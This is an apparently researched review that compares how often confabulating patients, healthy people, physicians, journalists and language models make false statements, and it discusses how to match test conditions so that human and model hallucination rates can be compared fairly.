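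Dalla Barba and colleagues gave the battery twice, about a year apart, to 13 patients who confabulated. The patients produced 471 confabulations the first time and 396 the second, or 22% and 18% of all answers. Questions about personal episodes drew the most confabulations. More than a third of the confabulations were habits that the patient mistook for a particular event, such as reporting a normal day at work when asked about yesterday. The 13 healthy people in the study, some of them the patients' spouses, produced only "sporadic" confabulations, for which the paper gives no number.

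Patients confabulated again on 45% of the questions they had confabulated on a year earlier, and 73% of those repeat confabulations were of the same type as before. Their false answers were evidently not random, although they were far from consistent.

### Patient C

Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, gives a full set of scores for C, a 61-year-old man who admitted to drinking a bottle of whisky a day. C said the month was December and the year was 1976, when it was August in the early 2000s. Both answers count as confabulations under the battery's rule for dates.

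Many of C's statements had once been true. He said he had worked as an aircraft technician the previous year, a job he had held 30 years earlier. He also said he hadn't seen his brother for a long time because his brother had emigrated, but his brother was visiting him every week.

Kopelman tested C on an English translation of an earlier version of the battery. He compared C with AB, an earlier patient who confabulated heavily; with D and E, two brain-damaged patients he described as non-confabulating; and with the average of two controls of similar age.

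| Category | C | AB | D | E | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal facts | 7 | 4.8 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Personal episodes | 11 | 15.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Orientation | 9 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General knowledge | 2 | 7.8 | 1 | 0 | 5.0 |
| "Don't know", general | 1 | 1.3 | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| "Don't know", personal | 5 | 7.5 | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |

C confabulated most about personal episodes and orientation, where the healthy controls did not confabulate at all. But the controls confabulated more than he did on general knowledge and on the general "don't know" questions. If the scores are simple counts, 32 of C's 35 confabulations were about his own life or present situation, while seven of the controls' nine were about the wider world. A test of general knowledge alone would have made C look more reliable than the controls.

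Patient E in the table was labelled a non-confabulator but matched C on personal facts and on the personal "don't know" questions, so the test results don't fit the clinical label. Kopelman doesn't give the number of questions in each category, which rules out calculating a rate. The later battery's figure of 15 questions per category can't be used instead, because AB scored 15.3 on personal episodes.

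C's general-knowledge errors were also fairly ordinary. He thought Marilyn Monroe and the Pope had been assassinated, which Kopelman calls inaccurate but understandable. Many healthy people hold similar beliefs, which would count as wrong answers or popular misconceptions in a quiz.

### Other ways of counting

The Provoked Confabulation Test also measures only confabulations that an examiner draws out. In the Nijmegen-Venray Confabulation List, professional caregivers rate 20 items about a patient's everyday behaviour, so the list covers spontaneous confabulation as well.

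Yvonne Rensen and colleagues, who developed the list, tried it on 28 patients with Korsakoff's syndrome and 24 other long-term heavy drinkers with impaired thinking or memory. Caregivers' ratings agreed well with each other and were related to scores on the Confabulation Battery and the Provoked Confabulation Test. But *Identification and Evaluation of Neuropsychological Tools* (Heirene, John and Roderique-Davies, 2018) points out that the caregivers knew each patient's diagnosis. Someone who expects a Korsakoff patient to confabulate may notice more of it. The list also has no norms for healthy people. Reliability is a weak point of the whole field. Heirene and colleagues examined 43 studies of all kinds of tests for alcohol-related impairment, and only four reported any reliability figure.

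A third method counts intrusions, the false words that people add when they recall a list. The count is objective, and relatives don't have to check it. Schnider and colleagues cite unpublished data in which 100 healthy people averaged one intrusion across an entire standard word-list test, and half of them produced none or almost none. The 16 patients produced between 0 and 65. The healthy average isn't comparable with the 40% and 55% rates for critical lures, because it counts words over a whole test and those rates are percentages of lists.

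These methods measure different things. *Forms of confabulation* (Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues, 2012) studied 29 patients with severe memory loss and found only a weak correlation (0.22, not statistically significant) between intrusions and confabulations on Dalla Barba's questions. One patient, a 34-year-old man, told staff that he was a spy and that armed soldiers had landed in his garden by helicopter. He gave more confabulated answers than anyone else but added only one false word to the list.

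Test questions can also miss people who confabulate freely in daily life. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* (Belli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2020) describes a man with Alzheimer's disease who was certain his sister was stealing from his house. His relatives reported florid confabulations, but he scored zero on the battery. A woman who talked about journeys she had never made confabulated in only five of her 165 answers.

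Belli and colleagues' scoring may have been lenient. They recorded no wrong answers and no abstentions for either patient, which would mean the man answered all 165 questions correctly, although he could remember nothing of a short story after a delay. Still, a low confabulation score on one set of questions doesn't guarantee that a person or a model won't make things up in other circumstances.

### What healthy people score

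Published reports conflict on how healthy people score on the battery. Nahum and colleagues write that healthy people normally produce no confabulations in any part of it. Dalla Barba and colleagues found a few, and Kopelman's two controls averaged nine. The teams probably distinguish errors from confabulations differently, particularly on general knowledge, where healthy people often get things wrong. All three sources are consistent with a rate near zero for questions about a healthy person's own life.

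Two later studies by Dalla Barba tested larger groups. *The confabulation battery* (2018) provides norms from healthy French and Italian people so that clinicians can compare patients with them in each category. *Screening for confabulations with the confabulation screen* (2020) tested 97 healthy people and 30 patients on both the full battery and a short version with ten questions about personal episodes. Evaluators using the battery should start from the 2018 norms rather than a patient study's control group.

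A smaller experiment by Schnider and colleagues is more useful for a comparison with models. They wanted to know whether patients confabulate to fill gaps in their memory, so they asked 15 questions about real people, places and words and 15 about invented ones, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a water-cove?" The examiner told people to answer as well as they could and didn't mention that some items were invented.

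Twelve healthy people answered an average of 0.8 of the 15 invented questions, or about 5%, with a margin of error of roughly four percentage points either way. None answered more than three. The 5% rate is well below the 30% for witnesses asked about details that weren't in a film, but those witnesses had more information to base an answer on.

The experiment closely resembles the part of HalluLens that asks models about things that don't exist, where 13 models from 2024 made things up at rates from 7% to 86%. The healthy people's rate of 5% was lower than all of these, but the comparison is rough because the healthy group was tiny, the invented names were different, and a clinician asked the questions face to face, which may discourage bluffing. The 5% figure is too uncertain to quote as the human rate, but it is a reasonable guess for planning a larger study.

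Schnider's spontaneous confabulators answered 3.2 of these 15 questions on average, and the other patients answered 1.1. Neither figure differed reliably from the healthy group's, although one patient answered eight. Nahum and colleagues gave a similar list to 25 patients, of whom 20 invented nothing. The patients averaged 0.6 answers, or 4%, slightly lower than the healthy people in 1996. However, the patients who answered these questions also tended to confabulate more on the battery (correlation 0.69), so a readiness to fill gaps may still explain some confabulation.

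### Why patients are a poor standard for a model

Patients have the highest confabulation rates, but researchers usually choose them because they confabulate, so their rates are a misleading comparison for a model's. Triviño and colleagues were testing a treatment, so they admitted only people who gave confabulated answers on a 60-question Spanish version of the battery, and turned away two spontaneous confabulators who didn't. The 20 patients in the trial confabulated on 18 questions on average, or 30%. That rate depends heavily on the entry rule, and would have been lower if the researchers had tested every patient in the hospital.

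Patients' rates also depend on when in their illness they are tested. Kopelman writes that spontaneous confabulation usually subsides within nine months to three years, and sometimes sooner. One of his patients confabulated profusely when she entered hospital but had stopped within about a month. The 13 patients in the year-long study changed little, but all of them were past the early stage of their illness. Because the groups are this small and the causes range from strokes to tumours, replacing a few patients could shift the average considerably.

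The largest problem is that patients confabulate mainly about their own lives, while model benchmarks ask almost entirely about general knowledge. La Corte, George and colleagues (2011), in *Distorted Temporal Consciousness and Preserved Knowing Consciousness in Confabulation*, describe a patient who confabulated about their own past, present situation and plans, but not about general knowledge. A model has no childhood or wedding to remember, and it knows today's date only if someone supplies it or it can look it up, so a wrong date may show only that the model had no access to the right one.

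An examiner also has to check what patients say about their lives, usually by asking relatives, who may be mistaken or absent. An evaluator can instead check a model's account against the earlier conversation or a log of its actions.

### What is worth borrowing

The battery's deliberate "don't know" questions would suit a comparison between people and models. "Don't know" is the right answer to 30 of the 165 questions, but a respondent who gave it every time would do badly on the other 135. Mixing the two kinds of question also makes it harder to guess which answer the examiner wants.

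The original questions would need replacing, because a model has read far more than any patient. The identity of Marilyn Monroe's father is no longer a safe example of an unanswerable question, since a DNA test reported in 2022 identified him as Charles Gifford. The Spanish version asks who won the World Cup in 1977. There was no football World Cup that year, but Australia won the rugby league one. Schnider's list of invented places includes Premont, which is a small town in Texas. A well-read model could give a true answer to any of these and lose marks for it. Made-up words such as "adikapo", whose meanings the Spanish version also asks for, are less likely to have a real answer.

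The personal "don't know" questions work differently for people and models, because a person did something on 13 March 1985 and has almost certainly forgotten it, whereas a model did nothing that day. An evaluator could instead ask both about details missing from a text they have just read, as in the witness experiments.

An evaluator could also use the division by type of knowledge, reporting separate rates for general facts, word meanings, the present situation and events within the test itself, with the same number of questions in each for people and models. C's scores show why an overall rate isn't enough. He confabulated nearly four times as much as the controls in total, but less than half as much as they did on general knowledge.

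## Studies that gave people and models the same task

Only a few researchers have given people and language models the same task and counted the false statements each made. Most of them worked in hospitals, where doctors write summaries every day and researchers can check them against the patient's notes. Others borrowed word lists from memory research, or paid members of the public to answer questions they had also put to a model. The results conflict, and nearly all the models tested are now old.

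### Hospital summaries

When a patient goes home, a hospital doctor writes a discharge summary to tell the next doctor what happened. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) compared physicians' summaries with a model's for 100 randomly chosen stays at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The stays took place from 2019 to 2022 and lasted three to six days each. A physician had already summarised each one as part of ordinary care. The researchers gave the notes from each stay to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo (released in November 2023) and had it write its own version of the summary's narrative part.

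Two hospital physicians independently read each pair of summaries without knowing who had written which. They checked both summaries against the full notes. Using the physician's summary as the answer key instead would have hidden any errors the physician made. The reviewers sorted errors into inaccuracies, omissions and hallucinations, and a third reviewer merged their lists.

| Errors per summary | Model | Physician |
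|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |

The reviewers found about 23 hallucinations in the model's 100 summaries and 31 in the physicians'. This difference isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show the rates are equal. By a rough calculation from the published spread of scores, the model's true average could be anywhere from 0.22 fewer hallucinations per summary than the physicians' to 0.06 more. The differences in inaccuracies and omissions were significant, and both favoured the physicians.

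Omissions account for about four-fifths of the gap in total errors. They aren't confabulations, since leaving a blood test out of a summary isn't a false statement about it. Inaccuracies are closer because they are false statements, and a witness who calls a green jacket blue should count for the same reason. Adding inaccuracies to hallucinations gives 1.16 false statements per model summary and 0.96 per physician summary. The physicians made slightly fewer false statements overall, though slightly more that the reviewers called hallucinations.

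Some of the physicians' hallucinations may have been true. A physician may know something that isn't in the notes, such as what the patient said that morning, and a reviewer with only the notes would mark it as invented. Williams and colleagues raise this possibility, along with the simpler one that physicians misremembered what had happened. Their data can't separate the two. The model had never met the patient, so unwritten knowledge can't explain its 23 hallucinations.

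The reviewers rated the two sets of summaries about equally good overall, giving the model's 3.67 out of 5 and the physicians' 3.77. They rated the model's summaries as potentially more harmful, though both sets averaged below 1 for harm on a scale from 0 to 7. The reviewers may sometimes have guessed who wrote a summary, because the physicians' summaries contained more abbreviations and more blanked-out personal details.

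#### Patients who don't exist

In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care electronic health records* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), seven doctors in British general practice wrote records for 70 imaginary patients, each with ten visits. A different doctor then summarised each record, as did GPT-4, a model from 2023. Both were told to write about 100 words for a clinician about to see the patient. Because the patients were imaginary, neither could know anything about them that wasn't in the record.

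Three more doctors from the group rated each summary. In their comments, they identified 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the doctors'. They called only one of the 23 a hallucination. In that case, GPT-4 wrote that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because the condition was getting worse, but according to the record, the patient had tolerated the lower dose and the repeat blood test hadn't been done.

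The error totals of 11 and 12 suggest that the model and the doctors were similarly accurate. The hallucination counts, one for the model and none for the doctors, are weaker evidence. Raters guessed the author correctly about 90% of the time, although nobody had told them, and people rarely call a colleague's mistake a hallucination. The totals come to about one error for every six summaries, compared with roughly one false statement per summary at UCSF. The simulated records were simpler, which may explain some of the gap. The UCSF reviewers were also searching for errors, whereas the British count relied on what raters chose to mention.

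#### After a doctor has edited the draft

Hospitals expect a doctor to correct a model's draft. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, using 100 real admissions from December 2023 at NYU Langone Health in New York. The model was part of the hospital's record software and presumably from the GPT-4 generation. Ten junior doctors had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to edit each summary, without knowing whether a physician or the model had written it.

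Senior physicians then compared the edited versions and judged that the model's contained more confabulations, by an average of about one point on a ten-point scale. Because this is a rating, it can't be converted into a number of false statements per summary. The junior doctors had changed less of the model's text (32%) than of the physicians' (45%), perhaps because the model's text read well enough that they didn't suspect errors.

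Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, point out that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record may be too short to catch subtle errors. They also worry that doctors could make more errors when working from a model's draft than when working alone. They describe the extra confabulations as a trend seen in other studies, but they cite only the UCSF study, which they both worked on. That study found more errors overall in the model's summaries, but not more hallucinations.

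#### Studies published in 2026

The 2026 comparisons with doctors used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) examined the one-sentence introduction that emergency doctors write in a patient's notes. GPT-4o wrote its own sentence for 99 visits, and an emergency physician rated each pair without knowing who had written which sentence. The instructions defined accuracy as being factually correct and free of fabrication, and on this measure GPT-4o averaged 4.18 out of 5 and the doctors 3.40. One reviewer preferred the model's sentence because it didn't have an "invented" medical history.

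This is the best result for a model in any of these hospital studies, but the design favoured the model. The reviewers judged both sentences against notes from the patient's previous admission, which were also the model's only source apart from basic details and the reason for the visit. The emergency doctor had met the patient, so anything the doctor learned at the bedside would look unsupported. The same problem may have occurred at UCSF, but it is probably worse here because the notes came from an earlier stay. Golchini and colleagues excluded 12 pairs in which the doctor's sentence gave a different main complaint from the one supplied to the model, but they still describe their figures as likely upper limits on the model's advantage.

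For each patient, the model's instructions also included three sentences that doctors had written about similar cases, as examples of the format. Without these examples, the model had often confused old events with the current visit, such as by presenting a long-standing condition as a new complaint. The examples greatly reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them, so the result applies to a model with carefully prepared instructions.

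Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital in April 2025. Two clinicians rated each pair, and the median score for correctness was 5 out of 5 for both GPT-4o and the physicians. The raters reported no hallucinations in the model's summaries. However, they didn't have the patients' records, so they could have noticed a contradiction or something medically absurd, but not a plausible invention, such as a normal scan that never took place. They also had no separate score for hallucinations. Both raters trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%.

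Counting errors per summary puts whoever writes more at a disadvantage. In the Dutch study, the physicians' summaries averaged 204 words and the model's averaged 124. The UCSF reviewers found the physicians' summaries more comprehensive and less concise than the model's, so they were probably longer too. If their lengths differed as much as in the Dutch study, the UCSF physicians would have had a lower rate of hallucinations than the model, at about 1.5 per 1,000 words compared with about 1.9.

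A pilot at Stanford from August to October 2025 provides a more recent figure for a model. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* reports that physicians who gave feedback on 100 of the tool's summaries noted hallucinations in 2%, inaccuracies in 20% and omissions in 25%. The 2% looks far better than the 23 hallucinations per 100 summaries at UCSF, and newer models may well explain part of the difference. But busy doctors commenting on their morning drafts will miss errors that two reviewers would find in a deliberate search. Nobody collected the same feedback on summaries written by physicians.

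None of the studies that included doctors names a model newer than GPT-4o. Newer models can take in more text. Williams and colleagues left out any stay whose notes exceeded 31,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), because the version of GPT-4 available when they chose the cases could take only 32,000. Their comparison therefore didn't test stays with longer notes, where a tired doctor might also lose track of events.

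### Lists of related words

Hospital summaries test how well a writer sticks to a long record, while word lists test only whether a respondent reports a critical lure, such as *sleep*, that wasn't on the list. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave 12 such lists to six open models released in 2024. The first message contained the lists, and each of the next 168 asked whether a particular word had been on any of them. The researchers repeated the test with 30 variations in the wording and layout of the instructions.

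| Model | Critical lures accepted | Unrelated new words accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |

De Langis and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people accepted 70% of the lures from these lists. Every model did better, and the large ones were almost perfect. The smallest Qwen model accepted nearly a third of the lures, but it was bad at the task in general, since it accepted just as many words unrelated to the lists. If the test had not included unrelated words, its errors would have looked like a mild version of the human illusion.

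Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models through the Lens of Cognitive Psychology*, tested GPT-4.1 (April 2025) on 120 words from eight lists. It recognised every word that had been on the lists. It also accepted 11.4% of the critical lures, which are new words related to the lists, and 5.3% of other new words, a difference of about six percentage points. Two smaller models from 2024, Llama 3 8B and a version of Mistral 7B, rejected every lure. Cao and colleagues conclude that models, like people, are prone to falsely remember related words. That seems too strong, because two of the three models accepted no lures and the third accepted them much less often than people do.

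Neither study provides much evidence about whether models have better memories than people, because the list stays in the model's input. When the question about *sleep* arrives, the model can still process every word of it. A person who could keep the list on the table would also reject *sleep*. The advantage is obvious in another test by de Langis and colleagues, where all six models repeated lists of 50 digits almost perfectly. People can usually repeat about seven after seeing them briefly. The researchers call the comparison with human memory "inherently flawed". Cao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 solve arithmetic problems between the list and the test, as psychologists do with people, and it still recognised every studied word. Arithmetic keeps people from rehearsing the words, but it doesn't remove anything from a model's input.

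The models also answered immediately. De Langis and colleagues excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, because the human experiments require quick reactions. Reasoning models are now common, and one that checked the list before replying would presumably accept even fewer lures, but that result would be just as uninformative about memory.

But keeping the source in the input doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In a harder experiment, Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 980 pairs of made-up objects and locations, then asked about those pairs and 980 false ones that recombined the same names. The model accepted 17% of the false pairs when each name had appeared in only one pair, and 53% when each had appeared in 20. The share of false pairs it accepted also rose during the test, from 13% in the first 280 questions to 65% in the last 280, though it still recognised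 nearly all the genuine pairs.

This experiment is more informative to an evaluator than the word lists because the model made enough mistakes to show a pattern. Like people, it confused items that had appeared alongside similar items. These errors also resemble the ones a model makes in practice when it reads a long file on many patients or contracts and attaches a real detail to the wrong one. However, no people took the 980-pair test. The human results that Cao and colleagues plot beside the model's come from older experiments in which each item had at most four partners.

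#### A match with the human rate

Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) report a lure rate of 58.3% in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, close to the 55% they give for people. They tested an embedding model from 2023, not a chatbot. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a long row of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar rows. Search tools use such models to find passages related to a query. The researchers converted the words of 24 published lists into numbers and measured how similar each critical lure was to the words on its list.

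A similarity score doesn't show whether a word was on the list, so Barman and colleagues needed a threshold above which to count a word as "remembered". They tried values from 0.50 to 0.95 and chose 0.82, at which the system accepted none of the unrelated words and 58.3% of the lures. They stress that they didn't adjust the threshold to match the human rate, and there is no reason to doubt them, but they also call it a convention with no special standing in theory. A stricter threshold would still have excluded the unrelated words and would have accepted the same number of lures or fewer.

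Two other problems make the closeness of the two numbers weak evidence. The system's 58.3% is 14 lures out of 24, with one lure per list, so one more or one fewer would have moved the rate by about four points, which is more than the gap between the system and people. The 55% for people also comes from a recall task, in which students wrote down the words they remembered. The system's task was more like recognition, for which human rates are higher, such as the 70% that de Langis and colleagues cite.

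The experiment shows that words related to a list lie close to it in an embedding model, so any rule based on similarity alone will tend to mistake them for words on the list. This is a plausible account of one source of human false memories and a useful warning to anyone who builds a search tool. The experiment doesn't measure a confabulation rate, because an embedding model doesn't assert anything.

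### Yes-or-no questions and confidence

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) come closer to comparing what people and models claim to know. They used a program that applied logical rules to combine facts from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, into new yes-or-no questions. For example, the fact that Haruki Murakami did not win the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2016 could become a question about whether he did. They wanted questions that models hadn't seen in training and would have to work out.

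In January 2025 the researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person answered ten questions from a set of 2,000 that the researchers had checked by hand for ambiguity. After each answer, participants estimated the probability that it was correct, and a bonus scheme paid most for honest estimates. The main analysis covers 545 people. Five models answered the same 2,000 questions and rated their confidence.

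| Respondent | Correct | Average confidence | Overconfidence, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 35% | 95% | 60 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 68% | 94% | 26 |
| o1 (2024) | 81% | 96% | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 62% | 85% | 24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | 62% | 95% | 33 |

People were about as accurate as GPT-4o and the two Llama models, but they had a much better idea of how often they were right. Sun and colleagues excluded 43 people who gave at least half their answers less than a 50% chance of being correct, but this doesn't explain the difference, because including them would make people look even less overconfident. People were 15 points behind o1 on the questions that both answered, though Sun and colleagues describe them as only slightly behind. GPT-3.5 did worse than a coin toss, so something about the questions must have systematically misled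 it.

From GPT-3.5 to o1, the share of correct answers more than doubled while average confidence stayed at around 95%, so overconfidence fell because accuracy rose. Sun and colleagues tested nothing newer than o1, so it is unclear whether this trend has continued. The AA-Omniscience results show that current models vary widely in how readily they abstain when they lack the answer, so the 2024 figures shouldn't be taken as typical of models now.

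Average overconfidence can hide differences between confidence levels. When people said they were 100% sure, they were right 81% of the time, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate when fully confident. At lower confidence, the accuracy of people and the two models diverged. A straight line fitted to GPT-4o's answers puts its accuracy at 90% confidence at only about 54%, barely better than guessing. People were that accurate when they gave their answer a 50% chance of being right.

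Sun and colleagues suggest that models judge their accuracy only from what is in their training data and can't detect what is missing, whereas a person asked about Roman history can remember knowing little about it. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment didn't test it. GPT-4o's less confident answers were wrong more often, so its confidence ratings were informative. But they fell within a narrow range near the top of the scale, which someone who knew the pattern could partly correct for.

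#### Counting guesses as abstentions

Everyone in this study had to answer yes or no, so the raw error rates are a poor measure of confabulation. People were wrong on 34% of questions and GPT-4o on 32%, but many of those errors were guesses that nobody would have offered as fact. The confidence ratings help identify these guesses. People rated nearly 35% of their answers as 50:50, which on a yes-or-no question means "I don't know".

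About 46% of those answers were wrong. If an evaluator counts all of those answers as abstentions, people's error rate falls from 34% to roughly 18% of all questions, or about 28% of the questions they attempted. GPT-4o's confidence rarely strayed far from its average of 94%, so it would have almost no abstentions and its error rate would stay near 32%. The calculation is rough, and GPT-4o might have abstained more if it had been free to do so. Still, it suggests that people confidently stated falsehoods less often than GPT-4o, and that forced answers hid this difference.

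People and models also tended to be unsure about different questions. In a second experiment with 1,161 people, the correlation between human and model confidence was only 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. People's hesitation is therefore a poor predictor of which questions a model will get wrong, which supports Amodei's remark that models make things up in more surprising ways.

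In the second experiment, participants first answered alone, and then some saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1 and could revise their own. Seeing the model's answer raised their accuracy from 63% to 69%, but it raised their confidence more, from 67% to 78%. When they also saw how confident the model was, their own confidence reached 85%, with hardly any further gain in accuracy. This is a problem for human baselines collected online, because participants who secretly consult a chatbot will look both more knowledgeable and more overconfident than they would on their own.

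### References and news

Published writing is another source of human error rates, because anyone can check whether a reference supports the statement it follows. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, pooled 28 studies that had checked references in medical papers this way. About 25% of the references misrepresented their source in some way, and about 12% did so seriously. The same researchers' 2025 update, which included more studies, put the total at about 17%, with roughly half of the errors serious. Subramanian and Rosner's citation of the UCSF study for a trend in confabulations is a typical example of such an error.

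The best-known figures for models count fabricated and inaccurate references instead. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had ChatGPT write short reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references. Of these, 55% of GPT-3.5's and 18% of GPT-4's were to works that didn't exist. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantial mistakes, such as a wrong author or date.

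GPT-4's 18% and the medical researchers' 17% measure different errors, so using them to suggest that the two were about equally reliable would be badly misleading. The researchers' errors concern what a real paper says, while GPT-4's are citations to papers that don't exist. A model could also cite a real paper correctly and misreport its findings, and Walters and Wilder wouldn't have counted that. The medical papers had also passed through co-authors, reviewers and editors, while ChatGPT's text was a first draft.

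HalluHard, the benchmark that checks whether a model's cited sources support its claims, is a closer match to the medical reviews. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had the best result but failed on about 30% of claims even with web search. Search has made it much easier for models to find real papers, but evidently not to report them faithfully. The 30% is not directly comparable with the 17%, because HalluHard's questions are deliberately difficult, whereas a paper's author chooses the topic and can drop a claim that is hard to support.

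With news, the mismatch instead makes people look worse. For *Accuracy Matters* (2005), the journalism researcher Scott Maier sent stories from 14 American newspapers to the people used as sources in them and asked them to point out mistakes. The sources found at least one in 61% of the stories. Maier counted matters of judgement as well as fact, so a story could be included in the 61% just because a source complained that it had exaggerated something.

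Two decades later, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers that the mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a major accuracy problem in 20%. The largest category, at 31%, was poor sourcing, which includes missing or misleading references. Maier's survey had no equivalent category.

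The assistants' 20% isn't directly comparable with the newspapers' 61%, and the difference is not only that the 20% includes only major errors. The people in a newspaper story know things about it that no outside journalist could check, so they will catch small errors, such as a wrong job title, that the broadcasters' reviewers would miss. A newspaper story based on interviews also contains new information, while an assistant mostly condenses published reports. The nearest human equivalent is an editor who writes a short answer from the same reports, and neither study measured how often editors make errors in that task.

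## Matching information, time and permission to say "I don't know"

In many of these comparisons, one side could consult a source that the other had to recall from memory, or could decline a question that the other had to answer. Evaluators can control these conditions, and the right choice depends on the purpose of the comparison. But if people and models work under different conditions, evaluators can easily mistake the effect for a difference in how readily the two confabulate.

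### What respondents can consult

A respondent may answer from long-term memory, from a passage read a few minutes ago, or from a document still in view. A model's long-term memory is what it retained from training, so a closed-book test with search switched off is like a quiz a person takes without notes. A document in the model's input is like one open on a person's desk.

Language models have no good equivalent of a passage that people have read and handed back, because the text normally stays in the model's input. The simplest remedy is to let people keep the passage. An evaluator who wants to test recent memory could instead have both the people and the model take notes, then take the passage away from the people and remove it from the model's input before asking the questions. The results would then depend partly on the quality of the notes.

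Delay matters because people forget, and perhaps also because they get worse at knowing what they have forgotten. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, suggest the second effect as a reason why, in earlier research, pressure to guess changed people's recall more after a week than immediately. A model's trained knowledge has a cut-off date but doesn't fade from one week to the next, so no delay makes the two conditions equivalent. The evaluator can only report the delay and limit the claim to it, because a rate measured half an hour after a film is weak evidence of how often people confabulate when recalling events from last year.

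Search should be available to both the people and the model, or to neither. It roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's confabulation rate on HalluHard, so giving it to only one of them could decide the result. A test with search still needs an "I don't know" option. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that ordinary scoring rewards a guess whenever a search finds nothing useful, and that search may not prevent miscalculations.

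### Time, reasoning and repeated attempts

*Metacognitive aspects of memory* (2007) notes that people taking an exam decide how to divide their time between questions. A single limit for the whole test lets them spend ten minutes on one hard question and skip another, while a model usually receives each question separately. A generous limit per question makes the two easier to compare. It makes more sense to compare quick answers with quick answers and worked answers with worked answers than to match the number of seconds, since a model can write pages of reasoning in the time a person takes to read the question.

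Reasoning can change whether a model answers correctly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 each time, though there is only one. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the word letter by letter and got it right. A person who had to answer instantly might also get a question like this wrong, but hardly ever would with time to write the word out.

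Developers can also reduce errors by having a model answer twice and keeping the answer only if both match. This wouldn't help a person working alone. When Koriat and Goldsmith gave students the same general-knowledge test twice in a row, only 1.1% of the answers differed. An evaluator who allows the model several attempts is testing the model together with a checking procedure. The human equivalent would be two people who answer separately and then compare answers.

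### Questions that suggest an answer

The people and the model need the same wording and, as far as possible, the same experience before each question. Koriat and Goldsmith cite an experiment in which false information led witnesses to report, with high confidence, three perpetrators of a crime instead of two. In another, seeing possible answers in advance made people more confident in those answers, whether they were right or wrong.

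Earlier questions can influence how people answer later ones, and earlier text in a conversation could influence a model similarly. If people work through a list while the model gets a fresh conversation for each question, only the people can be misled on question 9 by something in question 4. The evaluator can instead give the model the questions in one conversation, in the order a particular person saw them, and vary the order between people. Questions with a false premise belong in a separate group, because they test whether a respondent challenges the question.

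### How people decide what to withhold

Free report lets a respondent decline to answer, while forced report requires an answer to every question. Koriat and Goldsmith compared the two with 71 students at the University of Haifa and 60 general-knowledge questions, such as the name of the first emperor of Rome. Some students wrote their own answers and others chose from five options.

The students first had to answer every question and rate the chance that each answer was right. They then retook the test for money and were allowed to leave questions blank. Everyone earned one shekel (about 50 US cents) for each right answer. Each wrong answer cost some students one shekel and others ten, though nobody had to pay if they ended up with a loss overall.

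| Test | Questions answered | Right, out of all questions | Wrong, out of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers, forced | 100% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| Written answers, errors cost 1 | 50% | 38.0% | 23.6% |
| Written answers, errors cost 10 | 43% | 38.5% | 11.9% |
| Five options, forced | 100% | 63.5% | 36.5% |
| Five options, errors cost 1 | 55% | 47.3% | 15.6% |
| Five options, errors cost 10 | 47% | 43.6% | 8.9% |

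On the written test, 53%, 24% or 12% of the answers given were wrong, depending on the rules. The rates differed because students withheld answers, including some right ones, not because they knew more under one rule than another. The heavier penalty doesn't seem to have reduced the number of right answers on the written test, but the students who faced it had done better in the forced round. After Koriat and Goldsmith adjusted for this, across both formats, the heavier penalty raised the share of given answers that were right from 81% to 89% and lowered right answers from 45% to 39% of all questions.

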